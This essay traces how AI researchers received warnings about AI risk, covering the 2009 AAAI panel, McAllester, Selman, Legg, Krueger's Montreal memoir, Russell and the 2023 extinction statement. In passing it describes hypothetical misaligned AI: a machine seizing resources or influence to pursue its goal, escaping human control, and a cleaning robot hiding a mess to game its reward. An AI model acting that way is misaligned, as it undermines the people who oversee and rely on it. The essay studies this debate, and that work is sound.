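*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records a 2023 interview in which Hofstadter took back much of his earlier scepticism, and he has since said openly that the speed of progress frightens him. That doesn't make him wrong about the book he read in 2005. The book's forecast date rested on a price curve that later flattened and a plan to copy the brain that nobody has carried out, and a careful reader at the time could have doubted both. But the researchers who told Moravec to expect a wait of centuries had even less evidence, whereas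 he had at least made some measurements.

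## The 2008 to 2009 AAAI panel on long-term AI futures

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, set up a panel to consider, among other things, whether people might one day lose control of intelligent machines. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Horvitz asked the panel to discuss what AI might achieve and when, whereas the British committee that protested about Warwick in 2000 had deliberately avoided predicting AI's long-term future.

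The panel's charge, which AAAI keeps on its website, cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity. Members were to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to separate myth from reality in public anxieties about AI. They were also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies limiting what autonomous systems do.

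Horvitz assembled a panel of 25 people, including himself and Selman. Most were prominent AI researchers at American universities, such as Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Andrew Ng of Stanford. David Waltz of Columbia had published one of the few forecasts of human-level AI to appear between 1971 and 1992. Vinge was not on the panel, nor was anyone else known chiefly for warning about AI. The panel's report is therefore a good guide to what established researchers thought after spending some months on the subject. Two members, Grosz and Stone, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz had intended "a largely field-internal reflection".

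The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the one on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the one on disruptive advances in the nearer term, and Waltz led the one on ethics and law.

### Asilomar

After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the 25 panellists met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In 1975, more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had met there to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. That meeting is a famous example of scientists taking responsibility for the risks of their work.

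In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the association between their Asilomar meeting and the biologists' 1975 meeting at the same site, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". In 1975 biologists had only recently learned to modify genes, were moving fast, and had just observed a moratorium on some of the research. By contrast, AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman added that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to think.

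Slow progress is a good reason not to hurry but a weaker reason to think the danger is remote, because progress could speed up and the panel's members disagreed widely about how long human-level AI would take.

### The interim report

The interim report came out in August 2009. McAllester's subgroup had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for governing autonomous machines. The report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. It included the subgroup's advice that researchers tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why scientists felt comfortable, and direct attention to AI's benefits and to shorter-term problems.

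The report gave no figure for this likelihood and hardly any reasons for the comfort. Campbell (2009) reported some reasons in *Smart machines*, an article for *New Scientist*. Panel members told a conference in Pasadena that July that they agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it would come ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. That was a fair description of AI in 2009. But the panel's shortest estimate implied a date of 2029, which matched the forecast of Kurzweil, whom the report used as its example of radical views.

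The advice on outreach also fits badly with the research that the report recommended. Members felt that more work on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, so that they could estimate how likely and dangerous each was. These proposals were sensible, and careful advocates wanted much the same. But if nobody had yet defined the event well enough to estimate its probability, the panel had little basis for telling the public that the probability was low. It could reasonably have made the weaker claim that its members saw no route to such an event at the time.

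The panel worried more about criminals, suggesting that future malware might learn about its victims over a long period and then secretly take harmful actions. Campbell described a virus that would monitor someone's messages and bank details on their smartphone, then impersonate them with little help from the thieves. Mitchell thought that organised crime could build it, saying, "If we could do it, they could." The other subgroups discussed who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and what happens to people who deal with machines that appear to care about them. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. Horvitz warned that researchers were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for them to understand. De Garis had already described his evolved modules that way.

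### Whose warnings the panel had in mind

The interim report contrasts two popular expectations of AI, utopia and catastrophe. It associates utopia with Kurzweil, and catastrophe with "popular novels and movies" about robots that escape control, without naming an author. The only other author it mentions is Asimov, for his laws of robotics, so Warwick and de Garis do not appear. The chairs wrote that some panelists saw the study as taking place amid "a perception of urgency by non-experts", and gave as an example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it.

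If sensational academic warnings had turned American AI researchers against the subject, one would expect the panel's report to mention them when it discussed the public's fears of AI. The chairs instead gave the example of Kurzweil, an optimist. The panel's charge had also named Good and Vinge, who had set out arguments that a sceptic could check, but the report left them out. A reader new to the subject would have thought that it came from one futurist and the cinema.

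The missing names are only modest evidence, though. The report is short, scientists often avoid naming colleagues they consider foolish, and the word "futurists" could cover both men. Warwick was also much better known in Britain than in America, and nearly all the members worked in North America. But Margaret Boden taught at Sussex, where Warwick had some of his most persistent critics, and Toru Ishida taught in Kyoto, near de Garis's old laboratory. At least two members had probably heard of these professors, yet the report did not describe them as part of the problem. The report reveals little about opinion in Britain, where AI researchers had named Warwick in print.

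The panel had no more control over its publicity than Minsky had in 1970. Campbell's article opened with "An invasion led by artificially intelligent machines". *The New York Times* ran a front-page story in late July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), in his blog post *The Singularity*, thought read like bad science fiction. The interim report followed within weeks, and the coverage may have made its authors keener to reassure people, but neither has said so.

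### Disagreement inside the panel

McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control, did not share the comfort described in the report. When a reader emailed to ask whether anyone had made progress in explaining that comfort to the public, he replied that many people had supported the report's wording. He himself thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

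McAllester described the idea to Fortnow as the second of two milestones. At the first, people would be able to talk easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became helpful. At the second, a computer would turn itself into a better version, which would do the same again. He thought machines would need this chain reaction before they could do everything people can. He wouldn't give a date for it, but said it could come within a couple of decades and was certain to come eventually. Fortnow disagreed entirely, because he believed people think in ways computers never can. The first milestone has now arrived before the second, as McAllester expected.

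Slate Star Codex also quotes McAllester telling a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines able to improve themselves would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his own blog he complained that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". He argued that since no one could predict when human-level AI would come, it was prudent to work on making it friendly. He expected early AGI to be safe, which would let researchers experiment on it before dangerous AGI arrived. McAllester was a well-established researcher and kept his position. His case suggests that a strong record could protect someone who raised the subject carefully, though it is weak evidence of what would have happened to a graduate student.

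He later worked out a proposal in McAllester (2024), *AI Safety*, a set of slides for a university course. He thought people would inevitably build AI with lasting goals of its own, because a company or an army that used it would outperform its rivals. He proposed that the law should restrict AGI to personal servants. Each servant's basic goal would be to fulfil one person's requests within the law, and that person would be responsible for what the servant did. With one servant for each person, the servants would also hold one another in check.

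McAllester himself raised the objection that a machine with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and to gather money and influence, since these help it achieve the goal. He answered that the machine's master would want the same things. That is true, but people who compete for power through tireless servants could still do great harm, and the servants can't check one another if one gets far ahead of the rest. Andrew's point about loyal machines, in his review of Warwick, had the same limit.

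Horvitz was less sure than his report sounded. On the American radio programme *All Things Considered* (NPR) in January 2011, he said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when asked whether he thought the singularity ridiculous, he said no, that there had been a mix of views, and that "I have mixed feelings myself". His slide presentation *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) summarised the panel's findings and included "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" where the report had put "overall skepticism". Both descriptions can be accurate if most members were sceptical and a few were not, but the public heard only about the majority. *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (IJCAI, 2009), the programme notice for the Pasadena session, lists Tambe and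 Waltz among the speakers but not McAllester. He may have been elsewhere that day, but his absence left the audience without the member who had led the discussion of control.

### The final report that never came

According to the interim report, the panel had not yet issued its final report. A book on the singularity reprinted the text three years later as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), with that sentence unchanged. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel lists the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a *New York Times* article, but no final report, so it seems none ever appeared. The panel also did not produce the definition of an intelligence explosion that some members had wanted.

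The book printed two replies. Itamar Arel, an engineer, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He considered deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, a promising approach. Vinge was much more relaxed. He agreed with the panel about the value of collaboration between people and machines, and wrote that "No one need cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the work, mostly for happy reasons.

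Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, objected to the AAAI panel's advice on reassuring the public. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born, and warned of mass unemployment, robot armies serving dictators, and a society in which wealth buys intelligence. He was more afraid of what the machines' owners would do with them than of people losing control of them. Hibbard also counted Kurzweil, along with the panel, among the voices calming the public, whereas the panel had treated Kurzweil as part of the alarm.

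Horvitz followed the panel with a series of studies at Stanford University, due every five years for a century. In *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), he gave loss of control its own heading and asked what research would help people understand it. He also asked whether premature anxiety might slow or stop useful research, and wrote that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Peter Stone, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired the first study, published in 2016. Two years later, Grosz and Stone still wrote that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

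### Selman's explanation

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman gave the most direct account of why its members had not been more worried. He wrote that they had thought AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings about risk "came from outside AI", and members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

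The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search that relied on a description of the machine's surroundings, but robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, the driverless car that panel member Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove around "blind". Once neural networks could recognise images and speech, researchers could connect them to all the older methods. Selman expected that combination to be a "game changer", though he was unsure whether machines would acquire common sense.

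He said the success of deep learning supported Moravec's view that slow computers had been the main obstacle to progress in AI. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed vastly more computing power and data. He noted that few people had predicted this success and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. He also credited large collections of human-labelled data and unprecedented commercial investment.

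Selman's slides partly support the common belief about the early warnings, whose tone evidently gave the panel a reason to discount them. But he named no one, and the claim that the warnings came from outside AI is only partly true. Moravec was a robotics professor, de Garis had spent years trying to build an artificial brain, and McAllester was in the room. By this account, researchers changed their minds because machines improved, including at vision. Politer warnings in 2009 might have won the subject a longer hearing, but they would not have produced those improvements.

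It was still unclear what to do after the change of mood. Selman wrote that biologists in 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban some of them, while AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition. He preferred building safeguards into the systems, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules to monitor them. By then, the conference where the panel gave its briefing had also held a session called "What If We Succeed?". Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recorded that a former AAAI president and Thrun shared the platform there with Sandberg, the critic of de Garis.

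In *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, Selman said the panel had generally felt that it was "almost too early to worry", and that this had been right at the time. He now gave more credit to advocates, naming the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, and to the fact that AI systems had started to work. Tegmark co-founded the institute, so some of this may have been courtesy. Selman also remembered a panel of 30 or 40 people, and the slides, written much closer to the event, are probably the better guide to which cause mattered more.

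## What careful advocates met in computer science departments

Selman recalled that the warnings his panel discounted had come from outside AI. A few people inside the field had the same worry and have described what happened when they raised it. Their accounts are limited evidence because nearly all of them were advocates, several spoke after events had made them look right, and people who feel vindicated may remember the mockery better than the answers they got. Documents from the time and accounts by people who thought the worry was silly help correct for this.

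### Apologising in advance

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He went back to university in 2003 to take a doctorate in AI, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind. He has said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he used to bring up AGI and its risks with DeepMind job applicants to see how they reacted, and "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". The applicants had chosen a company whose mission was to build AGI, so computer scientists elsewhere probably found the subject at least as strange.

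The name "AGI" came partly from this embarrassment. Around 2002 Goertzel, the researcher who defended de Garis's sanity, was editing a book about human-level AI with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but Legg came up with it independently. The new name let people describe their aim without implying that their colleagues' AI was fake.

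Legg's thesis on superintelligent machines won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, which existed to promote work on the subject. In 2011 he told the forum LessWrong that AI was the greatest risk of the century, and that the main obstacle to working on it was more cultural than financial. He expected the serious study of AGI risks to "remain fringe" until people believed that AGI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also worried that companies and governments that realised this late might panic and start a race.

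Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, acknowledged on his website that he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" to which he hoped he belonged. In the passage, which Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015, he wrote that since 2006 he had taken very seriously the idea that superhuman AI might change the world within 20 or 30 years. He found Kurzweil's book sensational but largely convincing, and thought progress in his own field supported the same conclusion. He offered few opinions about the consequences, said he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", and kept a list of news items that he called "singularity indicators".

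The page is undated, and it shows what Davison expected his colleagues to think, which may differ from what they thought. He went on to lead a large robotics laboratory. McAllester also held a secure position when he complained of dismissive academics. None of these witnesses reports losing a post or a grant because of their views, so established researchers seem to have faced mostly awkwardness. It is harder to know how many others decided to keep quiet. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote that he was finding senior people who had never shown any concern in public but privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously.

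### Montreal, from 2013

The most detailed account is *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir that David Krueger published in instalments in 2026. Krueger took up AI largely because he feared it could cause human extinction. He now runs a campaigning non-profit called Evitable, so he had an interest in telling the story this way. He also told the podcast For Humanity that people have less than five years to change course.

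Krueger arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, which only a handful of groups then studied. He expected that the experts would either have good reasons not to worry about AI, be looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or have hardly considered the question. Most had hardly considered it. Over drinks, someone from his laboratory asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", after which things were hard to predict, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

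Krueger's argument was that a superhuman system with large ambitions would want resources, and might turn the planet's matter into something more useful to it. But his companions heard the conclusion first, and it was as alarming as anything Warwick wrote about 2050. Their reaction is better evidence of how mad the conclusion sounded than of how they would have treated the reasoning. Krueger tried to explain the argument afterwards but thinks he failed, and he admits that he doesn't remember the conversation very well.

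The next episode is better documented, because Krueger reproduced an email he wrote at the time. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which set out in detail how machines might far surpass people and then destroy them while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Newspapers simplified the argument, and AI researchers were annoyed. One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio played down the danger on Radio Canada and sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI risk.

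Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He wanted a radical refocusing of research, and he thought public awareness was worth some distortion in the media. Krueger wrote 21 of the discussion's 66 replies, and Bengio wrote 11.

Krueger writes that in this period virtually everyone he talked to mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. That may be how it felt, but a famous professor was willing to answer him eleven times when he was a master's student. Krueger's email to the group was also more hopeful than his memoir, saying that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

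He remembers the arguments against him as poor. Bengio, for example, pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Bostrom's case did not depend on brain size, though the objection is fair against anyone who measures intelligence that way, as Moravec came close to doing.

Krueger had hoped that Russell would settle the matter. Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook, which some 1,200 universities use, and he began speaking publicly about the risk at a conference in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article with Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark which warned that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Although he was an insider, deep-learning researchers around Krueger dismissed him as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approach built on hand-written rules that machine learning had overtaken.

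The label mattered somewhat for forecasts, since people who trained neural networks had a better idea of what those networks would soon do. But it did not affect Russell's main point that a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous however it is built. His group at Berkeley was studying how a machine could learn what people want, which is very different from hand-written rules.

By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Krueger recalls that when he told strangers at conferences he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would answer "That's cool" and name their own topic, such as computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs it was kinder not to ask about.

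### Who counted as an expert

Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2015 that the objection to AI risk kept changing. When he became interested in it around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were concerned, people replied instead that no real expert in the field agreed with them. Alexander described the first objection from memory but documented the second with articles from the time, including one headed "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better".

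Alexander answered with a list of ten eminent living researchers, including Russell, McAllester, Legg and Davison. The list shows that these researchers took the prospect of superhuman machines seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they thought such machines dangerous. Alexander included anyone with strong views on either a near-term singularity or extreme risk, so Moravec qualified even though he was delighted at the idea of robots succeeding humanity.

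The objection changed again in the comments below the post. One reader compared the researchers on the list to astrophysicists who expect to find microbes on Mars, because optimists are more likely to enter a field. Alexander replied that a critic could dismiss insiders as biased or outsiders as ignorant, but a critic who did both would have nobody left to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. This is logically possible, but an advocate facing both objections could no longer answer critics by finding a better-qualified believer, and would have had to persuade people with arguments or experiments.

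Sceptics described these years as a struggle against bad reporting. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He said superintelligence was so far off that people could write science fiction about it. When asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, researchers needed to think about it and design precautions. Advocates were asking for little more than that, and Alexander concluded that the two sides mainly disagreed about when to start.

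Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, made the best-known case for waiting when he compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that the time to start work depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

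The asteroid comparison is a good reply to Ng only if early work is useful, and Legg, who shared Russell's fears, doubted that it was. He had said on LessWrong that it was hard to make something safe before anyone knew how it would work, and that abstract analysis would be "very shaky". Some early work did prove useful. Krueger was among those who studied reward modelling, in which researchers train one model to predict what people will approve of and then use its scores to train another. Companies later relied on the method to make language models follow instructions, though Krueger insists that it does little to make them trustworthy.

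In the same article Russell accused the field of "various forms of denial". He had heard well-known researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so nobody needs to fear superhuman AI. Others said that machines had never killed millions of people and therefore never would. His main example was the first report in Horvitz's century-long series of studies, which stated that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected the cause was "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI from attack.

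He may have been right about the motive, but he was guessing. The sentence is about films, and a race of robots is not quite the same as superhuman AI. His list of bad arguments shows that some eminent researchers had not thought hard about the question, but not how many.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further, listing "AI Risk Denialism" as a keyword and drawing parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism. The comparison is unfair to the sceptics of those years. People who deny climate change reject measurements that most specialists accept, but in 2021 nobody had measured the chance that AI would escape human control, and specialists disagreed about it.

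### How advocates set themselves apart

Careful advocates tried to separate their subject from the robot uprisings people associated with it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, argued from a survey that few experts thought superintelligent AI a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness" but comes from giving an objective to a machine that pursues it more intelligently than the people who specified it, in ways they can't predict and may not be able to reverse. They added that nobody they were defending had called superintelligence imminent.

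Dafoe and Russell's second point separated them from the older warnings, most of which came with dates. Their first point separated them only from the films, because Warwick had said that machines need not be conscious to dominate people, and de Garis had imagined artilects that wiped people out without malice. Dafoe and Russell mentioned neither man, and instead named Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as earlier thinkers who had seen the danger.

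The surveys in dispute were less decisive than either side suggested. Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds of his respondents chose "more than 25 years", and he took this to mean that they saw no threat. Russell had given the same answer even though he was worried. Dafoe and Russell pointed instead to a survey that Bostrom had run among the most-cited AI researchers. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. But that figure combined outcomes that were bad on balance with catastrophic ones, so it doesn't measure how many feared extinction.

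The exchange led Etzioni to apologise for quoting an anonymous colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and to agree that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not change his view of the risk.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made the subject sound ordinary. Alexander wrote in his *Book Review* that it "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird". Bostrom had asked what would happen if a machine put all of humanity into frozen storage, whereas Russell began with social media and self-driving cars, where systems already do what their makers ask for rather than what those makers want. He then argued that more capable systems would have the same fault. His typical machine is Robbie, a household robot that has to work out what its owner means when she sends it shopping.

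Alexander admired the book but saw a drawback to this approach. The book drew on popular fears about fake videos and about algorithms that radicalise the young, which he thought the evidence did not support. Russell mentioned the counter-evidence, but a careless reader would miss it. In avoiding one sort of sensationalism, Russell had therefore relied on another for some of his credibility.

Other advocates treated the worry as an engineering problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others, discussed accidents with machine learning, often using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, learn to cover up a mess if its reward depends on seeing none, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues wrote that discussing such accidents did not require invoking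 superintelligent machines, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

Students could test such problems on small systems and publish the results. Krueger credits the paper, along with the first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with bringing the subject some legitimacy. But he thinks a "sanitized" version entered the mainstream, with the extinction risk taken out. He had made a similar complaint in 2015, when he told the Montreal group that the list of research priorities the Future of Life Institute published with its open letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to attract wider support.

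That letter used a third tactic, collecting signatures from established researchers. The three founders of DeepMind signed it. Signatures were the obvious answer to people who kept asking for experts, but their value depended on what each signatory meant by signing, which was hard to tell from a text mild enough for everyone to sign.

### What changed the reception

As machines improved, many researchers changed their minds. Aaronson was an early example. In his reply to Kurzweil, he had thought superintelligence less likely within a century than people supposed. After a program learned to beat everyone at Go without studying any human games, he wrote that honesty required him to take account of how well existing methods had worked on faster computers. Many of the AI researchers he trusted most had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying".

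Language models persuaded many more. In 2019 OpenAI was cautious about releasing GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini recalls representing Google at a discussion of GPT-2, where he went to argue that the caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody. But Carlini now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", because he won the argument only because the program was incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had understood the issue better. His account is useful evidence because a former sceptic gains little by telling it. It describes a professional disagreement with no ridicule on either side.

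From 2020, companies needed language models to do what users asked, so alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, became commercially valuable. Krueger remembers a time when students wanted to work on it while their professors called it a waste of time. Within a few years, by his account, nearly everyone accepted the problem as central, but most still did not think it threatened humanity's survival. During 2021 and 2022, he writes, professors as experienced as he was began asking him what they should do about the risk of human extinction. Even then, researchers who shared the fear first hinted at it to see how a colleague reacted.

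The change became public in 2023. In January, the editors of *Why Worry?*, Asterisk magazine's issue on AI, expected their biggest task to be persuading anyone outside a small community to take the problem seriously. By the time the issue appeared, the British prime minister had called AI an "existential risk" and, they wrote, "Our moms are scared." Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known pioneer of neural networks, and Bengio had publicly said they were worried. Legg told TIME that both had once thought he was "pretty crazy" for his forecast but no longer did. By then they expected human-level AI in five to twenty years. The change in Hinton and Bengio fit Legg's earlier claim that attitudes would change when people expected AGI in their lifetimes.

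Ridicule continued that spring. Krueger's 2023 magazine column *Facing AI extinction* began with the White House press secretary, who could not stop laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on earth would die.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that Krueger says he initiated. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the whole text: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders. Popular Science's sceptical report *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes him as saying that people wrongly believed there were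 only a handful of "doomers", when many others had the same concerns in private. Hendrycks had an interest in saying so, but Russell had said much the same about senior colleagues years before.

The statement was only one sentence long, which made it easy to sign but hard to interpret. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote within days, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he had signed it but did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read it as saying that AI deserved serious attention, like pandemics, without panic, and the headlines surprised him. The list of names therefore shows that many eminent people no longer minded being associated with the word "extinction", but it is a less reliable guide to how many of them expected extinction.

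In the autumn AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences, and more than a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics said the questions might reflect the concerns of the survey's funders, some of whom had backed campaigns on the subject. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth finding out whether most researchers considered the risk a concern. The funding is a reason to examine the wording closely, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, too many researchers gave such figures for the view to be eccentric.

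That October, senior academics went beyond a one-sentence statement with the paper *Managing AI Risks* (2023). Its many authors included Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Krueger. Many of them led the kind of machine-learning research whose practitioners had dismissed Russell in 2014.

The objections changed too. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that the year's progress might have made a future system more likely to go rogue and wipe out humanity, but doubted that this was among the world's most urgent problems. They described those behind the statement as "a powerful group of AI technologists". Other critics said the companies were advertising their products by calling them dangerous. Alexander's acquaintances had discounted the worry in 2007 because nobody important held it, but by 2023 some people discounted it because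 the people who held it were too important. Executives do have commercial motives, but Krueger points out that work on the risk began before any of these companies existed, and Bengio was a university professor.

By 2026 the meaning of "skeptics" had reversed. In 2019 Russell used the word for people who thought the risk negligible. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) counted Russell himself among the "skeptics", meaning those who doubted that the race to build AI was safe. He told the magazine that the heads of the main companies each wanted to disarm but could not do it alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. In 1997 Warwick had made a similar argument about armies.

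The subject still sounds odd to people outside the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained in September that a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 10 per cent may only mean that nobody knows, while most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds. But researchers no longer have to apologise for raising the subject. That month Christiano, who ten years earlier had co-written a paper on safety problems such as robots breaking vases, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

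## Other explanations for the stigma, and evidence that the warnings helped

Most AI researchers who came to take the danger seriously did so because machines improved. That explains why the stigma faded but not where it came from. The usual account blames Warwick, de Garis and the singularity forecasters. On this account, later and more careful advocates such as Legg, Krueger and Russell would have been taken more seriously if those men had kept quiet. That claim is much stronger than saying the early warnings embarrassed AI researchers, which they plainly did.

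For the claim to be true, the people who stared at Krueger in Montreal must have known of early figures such as Warwick and de Garis, connected him with them, and listened to him less as a result. If this happened often, critics should have named the early figures when they dismissed the later ones, and advocates should have had an easier time where few people had heard of the early figures. Neither test is conclusive, because people can pick up contempt for a subject and forget where they got it.

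### The early names in later dismissals

The clearest case comes from Warwick's old department. After Hawking warned the BBC about AI in 2014, Mark Bishop replied in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that such predictions were not new. He recalled that Warwick, his former boss, had forecast robots with the brain power of a cat and then machines that would "usurp and subjugate us". Bishop wrote that he had not agreed then and still did not.

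Bishop argued that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, drawing on Searle, his own "Dancing with Pixies" argument and Penrose. Warwick's failed forecast played no part in his reasons, so he would presumably have told Hawking the same if Warwick had stuck to control engineering. He also agreed that AI might threaten humanity's existence, because badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict to catastrophe.

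The journalist Martin Robbins came closer to stating the usual account. In an early 2014 VICE article, *We Must End Our Obsession with Robots That Look Like Humans*, he quoted the cover of *March of the Machines* and wrote that such extravagant claims had been "damaging the reputation of our soon-to-be robot overlords for decades". He was concerned about the reputation of robotics, though, and thought that people who expect androids undervalue the robots they already have, such as vacuum cleaners and drones. He also blamed films, a misreading of Moore's law, and stage-managed demonstrations of Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, whose engineers controlled many of its functions remotely. He did not mention anyone who was trying to study the dangers of AI.

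A philosophy paper published ten years later shows how a careful advocate could suffer by association. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) named Kurzweil, Warwick and Bostrom together as authors who had tried to give the singularity scientific support. Spiegel granted that their arguments varied, but answered them all with one objection, that Moore's law describes hardware, may not hold for ever, and is not enough to produce a singularity. The objection is fair against Kurzweil but hardly applies to Bostrom, whose main worry was what a superintelligent machine would do with a badly chosen goal, however long it took to arrive. Yet Spiegel cited Warwick on the same footing as the other two, not as a crank.

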